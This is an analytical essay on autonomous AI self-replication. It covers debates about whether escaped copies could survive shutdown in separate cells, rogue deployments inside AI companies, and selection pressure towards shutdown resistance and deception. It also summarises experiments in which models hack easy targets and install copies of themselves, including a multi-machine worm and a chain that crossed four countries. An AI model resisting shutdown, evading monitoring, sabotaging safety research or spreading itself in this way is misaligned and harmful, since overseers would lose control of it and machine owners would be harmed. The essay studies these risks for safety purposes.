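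One commenter objected that the copies might have more compute than the AI companies, since a system good enough at hacking could take over more than 90% of the internet. But most machines on the internet are weak. If two million cheap TV boxes have about as much computing power as 40 data-centre processors, a billion would match about 20,000 processors, which is fewer than a single large AI data centre has. The objection holds only if the copies can also take over the data centres, whose owners have the most reason to notice.

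Segerie's better reply was that the copies would not have to do all the research themselves. Developers of open-weight models keep finding ways to make models smaller, cheaper and easier to run across many machines, and they publish the results. A rogue population could adopt each improvement. It would then stay roughly as far behind the leading companies as open-weight models are, however little compute it had.

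I think this weakens Ngo's argument quite a lot. But the biggest improvements come as new models, and a copy that replaces its own weights with a new model's may be handing its machines to a system with different goals. A copy that cared about its goals would therefore have a reason to refuse, though one that was merely carrying out an instruction to spread might not.

### Hundreds of separate cells

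Ngo also argued that the more work the copies did, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. He thought it would be hard to stop crime but relatively easy to stop criminals from paying for compute.

Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, disagreed that the copies would be shut down. He argued that if they had money and worked in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security methods, a mistake that exposed one cell would not expose the others. He pointed out that insurgencies and hacker networks have been very hard to eliminate completely, even when governments have put enormous resources into it. He didn't think the copies would need superhuman ability to survive this way.

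Wijk claimed only that copies about as capable as people could be hard to get rid of completely, even if governments worked together on it. He explicitly did not claim that rogue AI systems could get even 5% of the world's AI processors. He thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and that their position would get worse as people handled new processors more carefully. He also did not claim that survival skills alone would let them take over or do significant damage. For that they would probably need much greater abilities, far more resources, or an existing place in something like the military.

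So Wijk and Ngo disagree less than they first seem to. Ngo says the escaped copies couldn't compete, and Wijk accepts this unless something holds the companies back. Wijk says the last copies might be hard to get rid of, but Ngo's argument doesn't really depend on getting rid of them all.

Staying separate would protect the cells, but it would also make it harder for them to train a better model. Training one usually takes a great many processors working closely together, and cells that avoid contact can't pool theirs. If they do make contact, investigators who find one cell have a way to find the next. A hundred cells that each ran a very large model would also need about 16,000 data-centre processors between them, according to an estimate Wijk made elsewhere in the thread. Ngo would call that a large criminal organisation, which the police have many ways to detect.

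The comparison with insurgencies seems to me the weakest part of Wijk's case. Insurgents often survive because some local people shelter them, and few people would shelter rogue copies. But a government that captures most of an insurgency's members has usually beaten it, whereas a single surviving copy of an AI system could rebuild the whole population of copies.

### Copies at large during a slowdown

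Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with Ngo that ARA was not very compelling as a threat by itself. His main worry was that if AI development became so dangerous that people wanted to slow it, rogue copies would keep improving and could overtake the models of companies that complied and stopped improving theirs.

Copies might also be harder to slow down than companies. An ordinary AI project needs human employees, which makes it easier for a government to track and shut down. It is also short of skilled labour, while a rogue population that could do some AI research would have a vast supply. Greenblatt suspected that a complete defence might require measures that organisations would refuse to take, such as releasing huge numbers of their own AI agents.

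He said that if people made a serious effort to slow AI down, having quite powerful AI systems at large might make that effort "20% less likely to work". If it would otherwise have a 50% chance of working, that would lower the chance to 40%, or to 30% if he meant percentage points.

Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could easily restrict rogue copies too. He compared worrying about them to worrying about North Korea while the United States and China race to build something far more destructive than nuclear weapons. In his analogy, North Korea's programme would always be much smaller and would fall further behind, and if there were enough political will to stop the race, China could also put pressure on North Korea.

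The real North Korea only partly fits this argument. It built nuclear weapons despite years of sanctions, some of which China voted for, so a small, determined outsider can be hard to stop even when the great powers agree. But it has not come close to defeating any of them.

Greenblatt thought Ngo was probably right about throttling the copies, "maybe 60% likely". His two figures together imply that all of the harm would come from the other 40% of cases, where the copies would ruin about half of the slowdowns that would otherwise have worked. Both figures are guesses from forum comments, but they illustrate how a population too weak to win could still matter a great deal, especially if people were counting on a pause to keep them safe.

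### Why the inside of a company may be worse

Wijk had suggested that if tests showed an AI system clearly couldn't manage the security needed to avoid shutdown, that would be a fairly strong argument that it posed no threat. Greenblatt pointed out that such a system could still do serious harm with the access its own developer had given it. Wijk conceded that his argument applied only to rogue agents operating independently.

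A copy inside an AI company is already in data centres that hold some of the best hardware in the world and the company's strongest models, including unreleased ones. The company also trusts its own systems with sensitive work. An escaped copy has to find hardware while people hunt for it, and may have to make do with an open-weight model. Ngo argued that while the rogue copies were trying to survive, people would be deliberately deploying millions of other AI systems, some of them to build better AI. Any of those systems might be misaligned too.

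Redwood Research also argues that an AI system that is not wildly cleverer than people would need to take a great many actions to gain enough wealth, weapons or influence to threaten the world. If the company is monitoring the system, each action is a chance to catch it. Starting a rogue deployment takes far fewer actions, and afterwards the company's safety measures no longer apply. The dangerous moment may therefore come early and look minor. Even a rogue deployment with very little compute might use that compute to try to get more.

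A person could also be the culprit. An employee might run a model without authorisation for personal gain, or skip the safety steps out of laziness. Senior managers might do the same during a power struggle. Hackers who broke in but couldn't get the weights out could run the model on the company's own computers and use it remotely.

Redwood Research thinks internal rogue deployments might be a bigger problem than external ones, mostly because it is optimistic about preventing the theft of weights. The weight files are huge, so a company can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves its data centre. A model running without permission inside the data centre doesn't need to send its weights anywhere. How serious the internal threat is depends largely on whether the AI systems that help with research have direct access to the weights.

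Once people know about an internal deployment, though, it is easier to stop. They know where the data centre is and can shut it all down, or destroy it if they have to. Nobody could do anything similar to copies scattered across other people's machines. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a milder version of such a shutdown. Immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused much of the research-cluster work in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart. It says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitoring it now requires uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers.

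According to Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 concluded that AI models could already start small rogue deployments inside all four companies it covered, but were not yet good at hiding them. Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the study.

An AI system could also do serious damage inside a company without any rogue deployment. It might sabotage the company's safety research so that people wrongly believed the next model was safe. A search for rogue copies would find nothing, because every copy would be running where it was supposed to.

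I find the case for worrying more about what happens inside AI companies convincing for the strongest models, as long as companies can keep the weights from being stolen. The argument applies much less to open-weight models, which anyone can already download and which were Segerie's main worry. Some of the disagreement in 2024 came from people having different models in mind.

### How the companies changed their rules

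AI companies publish policies listing the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. Self-replication used to feature prominently on these lists. Ngo said the field had adopted it mainly as a benchmark that was easy to measure and roughly tracked other dangers, and that people had then mistaken it for a danger in its own right. He reported that Paul Christiano regretted how far this had gone.

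Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. According to Air and colleagues, version 2.0 in 2024 reduced it to a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require those safeguards. Version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

OpenAI made a similar change. Its first Preparedness Framework, adopted in December 2023, included self-replication in a category called Model Autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), splits that category. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, which means OpenAI measures it before releasing a model and must have safeguards ready if the model crosses a threshold. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a Research Category. OpenAI studies it, but as Air and colleagues point out, it no longer delays a release. OpenAI explained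 that its account of how the harm would happen was not mature enough.

The change is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI defines the category narrowly. It covers a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, but only "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". Cybersecurity is a Tracked Category, so a model that spreads by breaking into well-defended machines should still face restrictions there. But a model that is mediocre at hacking can still copy itself onto badly defended machines, as the small models in Palisade's experiments did, and it might not meet the cybersecurity thresholds.

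Since then, the rules have come to cover more of the danger inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, covers publicly released models and, in some cases, models used only within the company that might get around oversight. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework commits the company to halting further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, while smaller ones went ahead.

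OpenAI also promised in August to extend the framework to cover training as well as release. The plan is about monitoring, alignment and security, and doesn't mention restoring self-replication as a tracked danger. Anthropic's version 3.0 predates the summer's incidents.

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI to track self-replication again. It tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Palisade has since measured self-replication in the laboratory, and Wijk's argument about cells is a reason to think an outbreak might be impossible to remedy completely. Severity is harder to establish, because OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Wijk did not claim that survival skills alone would let copies do even significant damage. Amodei's botnet would meet that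 bar, at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

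## The view that competition among copies would do the harm without any plan

The 2024 debate was mostly about what escaped copies could achieve if they tried. On another view, competition among the copies would do the harm even if none of them planned it. If the copies differ slightly, those that earn more money or are harder to remove will leave more copies, so the population will drift towards whatever survives best.

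An early version of this idea involved unimpressive software called AI "weeds". Joelle Jenny, a former diplomat, contributed the scenario to a 2018 report on global risks and explained it in the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds*. Engineers build programs that tidy up computer systems and manage the flow of data, then make them more useful by letting them copy themselves, move between machines, avoid clashes with antivirus software and modify their own code. These abilities produce a population that evolves. The weeds slowly fill up memory and bandwidth, which is enough to leave the internet barely working. Jenny thought this would not be the end of the world, although she imagined weeds getting into air traffic control and nuclear plants.

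### Three conditions for natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made the general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals vary, new individuals resemble the ones they came from, and some variants leave more descendants than others. These conditions don't require genes or living things, so they could apply to AI systems too.

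Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends anything. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because lions with this habit left more cubs, not out of malice. Hendrycks also imagines two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and another so built into daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. People will get rid of the first more often, so systems like the second will become common without anyone having wanted that.

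Most of the paper is about companies and armies choosing which AI systems to use. Hendrycks expects competition between them to favor systems with weaker ethical constraints, because an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it. He concludes that once Lewontin's conditions hold, the only open question is how strong selection is. That is a large concession, because very weak selection might change hardly anything in the time that matters.

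### The point of no return

Segerie and Gedeon applied the argument to escaped copies in *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*. Their "point of no return" comes when a publicly available model can pay for its own survival and reproduction, and can adapt well enough to avoid detection and shutdown. They think eradicating it would then cost far too much.

They expect selection to then push the copies "toward a full takeover eventually". Selection would act on the copies' goals as well as their skills. A copy that happened to resist shutdown would outlast one that cooperated, and its descendants would inherit the resistance.

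They cite a computer simulation in which programs far too simple to plan anything evolved to play dead when tested. Charles Ofria, who ran it, wanted to stop his self-copying programs from getting faster, so he tested every mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs got faster anyway, because some mutants passed by not copying themselves at all under the test conditions, but copied themselves quickly outside them. Ofria eventually solved the problem by measuring the programs' speed in the main population instead.

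Segerie and Gedeon do not think every self-copying system would be past the point of no return. Early versions might be "very dumb", and people could probably stop any that caused enough disruption. In 2024 they guessed that the dangerous kind was between six months and five years away, but they did not expect the first systems of that kind to kill everyone.

Passing the point of no return would lead to disempowerment only if selection made the copies steadily more dangerous. In his reply, Ngo called the natural selection argument "a fairly weak one" without explaining why.

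### How a rare variant takes over

Suppose a common variant makes up 99% of a population and a rare one makes up 1%, but the rare variant leaves 10% more copies per generation. At the start there is one rare copy for every 99 common ones, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The variants are equally numerous when

1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 48 generations

| Generation | Share of the rare variant |
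|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 50% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. Hendrycks imagines several generations passing within minutes, but sending a one-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours. At three days per generation, roughly Zhou and Freeman's estimate for household devices, the rare variant would reach half the population in about five months.

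Reaching 1% in the first place is harder. A new variant starts as a single copy, which an accident can wipe out. In the standard model of a population of constant size, a variant with a 10% advantage disappears by chance more than four times in five.

The calculation also doesn't show whether the population grows, because a variant that survives better can spread through a population that is dying out. If defenders removed copies so quickly that each common copy left on average only 0.8 copies in the next generation and each rare one left 0.88, the rare variant would still make up about half the population after 48 generations, but a population that began with a million copies would be down to about 44.

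### Where the differences would come from

Selection can favor some copies over others only if the copies differ. Ordinary copying errors are unlikely to create much variation, because computers can check that a file has arrived intact. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that most computer viruses copy themselves without any mutation. They object that Hendrycks never makes clear what the main source of variation among AI systems would be.

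But agents with the same weights can still have different instructions. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether this variation would be enough. They gave 20 agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers over 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task.

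In one version of the market, an agent earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of a successful agent's. The agents didn't know the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory.

Over ten runs, the average number of tokens per problem fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although nobody had penalised accuracy. Working through a sum uses tokens, so agents that skipped the working survived but got the sums wrong. By the end, their prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every remaining agent descended from a single founder.

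In a second market, which fined agents for wrong answers but didn't charge for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%. When the researchers instead removed agents at random, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, a change that could be due to chance. So rewriting prompts doesn't by itself explain the collapse.

This is good evidence that competition can ruin a trait without anyone selecting against it. In the same way, a rogue population might lose its instructions to avoid harm if following them cost money. However, the researchers supplied the variation themselves by telling a model to rewrite the prompts.

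The objection therefore applies to copies that spread with fixed weights and fixed instructions, but not to agents that rewrite their own instructions and pass the changes on. Such agents might even evolve faster than living things, because they could work out improvements and keep them instead of waiting for helpful random mutations. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, makes this point about what it calls evolvable AI.

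### Dog breeding and life in the wild

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks relies on blind selection without saying so. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs, because people kill aggressive ones or stop them from breeding. The traits that evolve depend on what the breeder wants. At the moment people decide which AI systems to develop, sell and discontinue, so Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated. Domestication doesn't make AI safe, because armies may want lethal AI, just as some people breed fighting dogs.

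They also deny that fierce competition has to make products more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators require it.

This is a strong reply to the claim that markets will breed selfish AI, but it is much less reassuring about rogue copies. Boudry and Friederich judge whether AI is domesticated by whether people control its reproduction. They agree that the result could be a grave danger if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources.

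In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. So both sides fear much the same thing and disagree mostly about how close it is. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues admit that the self-replication seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but argue that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

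They also think breeding can go wrong while people are still in charge, because breeders can only test how a complex system behaves and may miss rare failures. Boudry and Friederich doubt that deception could build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Ofria's simulation is a small counterexample, although he eventually noticed the deception.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry returns to deception and argues that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works. That may be true of a chatbot but not of a rogue copy, since copies that defenders overlook would leave more copies than those they find. Defenders would therefore select for traits that help copies escape notice, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

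Another reason Boudry and Friederich doubt that feral AI would evolve blindly is that intelligent systems could plan their own evolution. But if some copies decide to expand while others stay small, and expanding gives them an advantage, the expanding copies will become more common whatever the others had planned. The copies could prevent this only by agreeing on limits and enforcing them on each other. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) is a first attempt to model such cases by adapting the theory of biological evolution to AI systems that design their successors.

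### Surviving without doing much harm

Even in the wild, the copies that survive best may not be the most harmful. A copy that takes over a whole processor is likely to annoy the owner, who will look for it. One that uses a little spare capacity on a neglected machine might last for years. Boudry notes that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal.

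A parasite that evolves to be less lethal can still do great harm. The myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits, at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had largely replaced it, because rabbits that lived longer spread the virus to more rabbits. The most common of these strains still killed roughly 70–95% of infected rabbits. Biologists also expect parasites to do more damage when several strains share a host, because a strain that holds back leaves more food for its rivals. AI copies competing for the same machine might face similar pressure.

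A commenter on Boudry's newsletter offers computer viruses and worms as a natural experiment. They have been spreading since the 1980s and have not taken over the internet, so self-copying software can persist without becoming dominant. But if most viruses copy themselves without mutation, as Boudry and Friederich say, their history is mainly evidence about what the people who wrote them could do, not about natural selection.

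The strongest objection to Segerie and Gedeon's prediction of an eventual takeover is that the copies might stay small. Selection has no foresight, so if growing bolder brings a crackdown, the bolder variants die out long before they are strong enough to win. Selection alone would produce a takeover only if each step towards it helped the copies that took it. Capable copies might plan their way past the crackdown, but then the danger would come from their planning, not from competition alone.

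The objection is weaker against Jenny's weeds, which can do damage without a takeover. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports a stronger warning from Müller and colleagues, that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival. For that to happen, the population of copies would have to keep growing, which depends on how fast people remove them.

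Boudry and his opponents largely agree that AI self-replication should be restricted. Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete human control, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would need a way to measure when a deployed system has become too able to evolve. They recommend assessing the system around the model as well as the model. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, a test of the model alone would have missed the change, because the model's weights were the same in the first and last rounds.

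## Whether AI systems can copy themselves from machine to machine

Selection can act only on AI systems that copy themselves, and the other accounts of how AI could spread across the internet also depend on copying. Since at least 2024, researchers have tested whether models can copy themselves. In nearly every test they told the model to do so, so the results don't show whether models would copy themselves unprompted.

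To spread, an agent has to take control of another machine and then get its weights and harness running there. In the earliest experiments, researchers gave the agent control of the other machine, and in later experiments they still helped in ways that affect the results a lot.

### Copying without breaking in

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested agents built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They gave each agent access to its own files and told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if a copy was running at the end, with its own model, and did not depend on the original. The Alibaba model succeeded in nine trials out of ten and the Meta model in five.

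In the trials behind these figures, the agents were told to start a second copy on "the local device", so they did not have to break into anything or even leave the machine. The researchers had already seen an agent copy itself between two networked computers, but they ran these trials on a single isolated machine for safety. The 90% is therefore a success rate for installing software, and some of the failures were basic. One agent suspected that its own model was interfering with the new copy and shut the model down, which also stopped the agent.

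*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), published by the same group in March 2025, reports a broader test of 32 models, each tried ten times. This time the copy had to run in a separate container, a walled-off part of the same server that behaves much like another computer. The instruction included a login for the container. The agent had to work out the rest, including which software was missing, because the researchers had deliberately left some items off the list it would find.

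Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The best two succeeded in seven trials out of ten, and a model with 14 billion weights, small enough for a decent home computer, succeeded in three. With only ten trials, a model that succeeds in seven could have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. But models that scored higher on a general benchmark also tended to do better here, which suggests that the ability to copy comes with being good at computer work and needs no special talent.

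OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own leading models could complete only a few of the key steps. Pan and colleagues suspect that those companies' harnesses kept the models from performing as well as they could. This is plausible because the models that succeeded at Fudan ranked well below OpenAI's and Google's on public leaderboards. So a model's failure in one test is weak evidence that it would fail with a better harness.

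### Scoring the steps separately

An agent that escaped onto the internet would have to buy or steal access to a machine and then keep that access. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, 20 groups of tasks that cover obtaining model weights, obtaining compute, installing a copy and keeping it running. In one task the model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another it has to buy compute from a cloud provider.

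According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading Anthropic model, scored over 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. The scoring was generous, because the model had ten tries at each task and only one had to work. If p is the chance of success on a single try, a score of 50% requires only that

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.067

A model that completes each task about once in 15 tries would reach that score. That success rate may be good enough for an agent that can fail unnoticed and try again, but not for one that loses its account after one failed identity check.

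AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports scores on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to install a copy of themselves on a machine and keep access to it. AISI thought models were still unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions, because the tasks were simplified and a real agent would have to do them in sequence without anyone noticing.

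Completing all the stages of self-replication in sequence is much harder than completing any one of them. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four only about 13% of the time if the stages were independent. They may not be, since an early mistake can spoil a later stage and an agent can sometimes go back and fix a mistake. Measuring the actual success rate therefore requires testing the whole sequence.

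### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave each AI agent the address of one target machine and told it to break in and set up a working copy of the model there. The target had suitable processors and enough storage. The agent had to find the target's security flaw, exploit it, take full control, transfer the files and start the model. A run succeeded if the model on the target answered requests.

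Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models copied themselves, while Anthropic's Claude models installed a copy of the 122-billion-weight Qwen model. The percentages in the third and fourth columns leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs (refusals) | Took full control of the target | Set up a working copy | Working copies as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 27 billion weights | 59 (11) | 58% | 33% | 27% |
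| Qwen, 35 billion weights | 31 (0) | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen, 122 billion weights | 124 (77) | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 36 (0) | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 43 (6) | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 40 (4) | 97% | 81% | 73% |

The largest Qwen model refused more than half the time, so leaving out refusals raises its success rate from 7% to 19%. Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of ability, and refusals are also poor protection with an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. But the 19% figure overstates the chance that a given request would lead to a copy, since the model refuses many requests.

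The 27-billion-weight model beat one more than four times its size, possibly because it belongs to a newer generation. Each model had fewer than 50 runs, so the difference could also be chance.

The Claude models progressed by getting better at moving a very large file and getting the model to run at the destination. Opus 4 took full control of the target in every run but set up only two working copies in 36 runs. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in, but it set up 29 copies in 36 runs. The break-in was so easy that success at it is little evidence of how these models would do against a well-maintained machine.

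The targets were deliberately easy to break into. Each had a planted flaw, lacked defences, and kept a login for the whole machine where an intruder would find it. Real websites rarely leave such a login exposed, so an intruder who broke into one would often still need another way to take over the server.

The 81% for Opus 4.6 covers only the first step in measuring how well Claude can spread, because Opus left behind a Qwen model instead of a copy of itself, and any further spread would depend on Qwen's abilities. The figure is still informative as a rough upper bound on what open-weight models will manage as they catch up, which is how Air and colleagues use it.

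### From one copy to the next

Rogue proliferation requires copies that can make further copies. Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine on which the 122-billion-weight model had installed itself, then set that copy to attack a new target with a different flaw. It set up a working copy in 10 of 114 runs, or 9%. They repeated this at a third step, where the model succeeded in 6 of the 94 runs without a refusal, or 6%. It refused in another 327 runs, and including those lowers the rate to 1.4%.

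The success rate fell from 19% to 9% to 6%, even though the weights were identical at every step. The copies took full control of their targets more often than the original had, in 94% and 96% of runs, and most of the failures came afterwards. The agent that broke in was supposed to hand the copying to a second agent, but it never started one in 50 of 107 runs at the second step and 61 of 90 at the third. Most of the remaining failures happened while the second agent was moving the weights or starting the model. Because the targets differed, and each copy had to work with whatever set-up the previous one had left, the experiment can't separate the causes of the decline.

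If an agent had one try at each step, the chance of completing all three would be about

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. An agent on the loose would probably not stop at one try, though. At 9% per try, a copy would need about eleven tries on average to produce another copy. It could afford that only if nobody noticed the failures and there were enough easy targets within reach.

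The 27-billion-weight model completed the chain from Canada to India by way of the United States and Finland. The researchers started it once, with an instruction that contained nothing about the later targets. The model exploited a different flaw on each machine it attacked, and each copy started the next attack. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes per machine. The last copy was working when the researchers stopped the chain.

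This proves that a chain is possible but doesn't give a success rate. If each step worked a third of the time, as the first step did in the main tests, an agent with one try at each would complete all three about once in 27 attempts. The researchers had also set up each machine to point to the next target, so the agent never had to search the internet for a suitable one. That search would have been a harder test than crossing three continents, because distance matters very little on a computer network.

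### Why many weak copies did better than one

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, ran a test closer to an outbreak. Their worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre processor. They released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines imitating office computers, servers and smart devices. Every machine had at least one planted flaw. The flaws included well-known bugs in common software and ordinary mistakes such as an unchanged default password. The worm had to work out which machine had which flaw.

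The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average the worm identified the flaw on 31.3 of the 33 machines (95%), took full control of 23.1 (70%) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper says it took over 73.8% of the network, but that figure is its share of the 31.3 machines whose flaws it had found. The chains of copies averaged five generations, and the longest reached seven.

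The model succeeded in only 44% of its individual attempts to take over a machine. In about two thirds of the failures, it found the right flaw and chose a suitable method but made a mistake in the code. A small model working alone may repeat the same mistake indefinitely, but in this network another copy could try the same machine later with a fresh line of reasoning, and sometimes it got the code right. The copies also shared what they had learned and avoided attacking the same machine at the same time.

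If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, three attempts would take over a machine 82% of the time and five would do so 94% of the time. The worm reached only 70% of the machines in a week, which suggests that the attempts were not independent. Some machines were hard for every copy because all the copies ran the same model and shared its weaknesses, such as relatively poor performance on web applications and Windows machines. More attempts can make up for careless mistakes, but they help much less when every copy lacks the necessary skill.

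The worm had a lot of help from its harness, which broke each attack into stages, kept notes and supplied relevant technical guidance. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier tests underrated small models because such models lack knowledge more than reasoning ability, and a harness can supply knowledge. The harness also supplied the published advisories on the three flaws newer than the model, and with their help the agent succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts.

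The researchers also built tools for the copying itself, because the model kept making errors when it tried to install the worm unaided. With those tools, the worm successfully copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over. Palisade's agents had no such tools, so the two groups' copying rates are not comparable.

In the main runs, only the worm's harness spread across the network, not its model. Five of the 33 machines were supposed to run the model for the others once the worm had hijacked them. But the researchers didn't have enough processors to run many such networks at once, so they ran the model for every copy on a shared pool of their own. They acknowledge that this may have made the worm spread faster. In a separate test on machines with real processors, the worm installed and started its own model in 22 of 32 attempts.

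Even so, it spread much more slowly than the early internet worms. It took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The network was also about as favourable as possible, since every machine had a flaw and could contact every other. Even there, the copies spent most of a week on 33 machines. If only one machine in ten had a usable flaw, they would have to examine ten machines for every one they could take.

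Several times, the agent changed its own code after a failed attempt, although the researchers hadn't asked it to. These changes are a small example of the variation that natural selection depends on. The researchers did not test whether any of them helped the worm spread.

### Smaller models and newer tests

Experiments since June have moved towards smaller models and less suitable machines. Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could complete many of the individual steps of replication on household devices, but made mistakes when combining them. A model with nine billion weights got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware the researchers tried. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test, as did stronger models. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without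 Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the simplified tests left out some security steps.

Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. The match would be on a simplified test, so it might not mean that small models could replicate in practice. In Palisade's tests, Opus 4 could take over every target but almost never completed the replication.

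WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan of the Fudan group has found in several recent experiments that models will break into remote systems and copy themselves there with only a little prompting. In the group's earlier tests, the researchers supplied the access, so those tests did not show whether models could break in themselves.

### Defended networks and closed models

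An open-weight model can therefore break into an easy target and install itself there, and its copy can do the same. The Palisade and Toronto experiments each simplified part of this task. Palisade's agents moved their own weights, but the researchers directed them to each target. The Toronto worm chose its own route through a varied network, but it used special copying tools and a shared model. A worm that could do all of this without help would be a considerable advance on both.

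Neither group had anyone trying to stop the copies. Defenders could do more than lower the success rate of each attempt. The Toronto worm overcame its mistakes by trying again, and on a monitored network each failed attempt would be another chance for somebody to notice. Defenders might also use the first copy they found to learn how to recognise the rest. Guan and colleagues say their undisguised worm left consistent traces, though they warn that a future attacker could use the same model to avoid detection.

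None of these experiments had a closed frontier model, such as Claude or GPT, move its own weights. Such a model would have to reach its weights inside its developer's data centre, get them out, and find hardware that could run them. These are different problems from the ones that Opus 4.6 solved. Air and colleagues mention that another Anthropic model, Mythos, found and exploited real flaws and escaped from a test environment, but it did not transfer any weights.

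In principle, a model could reproduce without copying the file that holds its weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which tiny models train their offspring instead. These models have between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, and in the simplest case the offspring learns only to repeat the process. The method is far from giving a frontier model an easier way to reproduce. An offspring with all its parent's abilities would have to learn everything its parent knew, and training a model on its own output can ruin it.

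A frontier model might have more success installing an open-weight model elsewhere, as Opus 4.6 did, but that model would be weaker and might not share the frontier model's goals. A thief could also do the hardest part for the frontier model by stealing its weights and starting the first outside copy on suitable rented processors.

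## Whether AI systems would spread without being told to

In almost all of the copying experiments, researchers told the model to copy itself. An AI system could also start spreading without being told to, and what might stop it depends partly on what triggered the spread.

An AI system can spread because a person orders it to. It can also spread as a means to an assigned task, for example because more copies would finish the work sooner, or to pursue an aim that nobody assigned.

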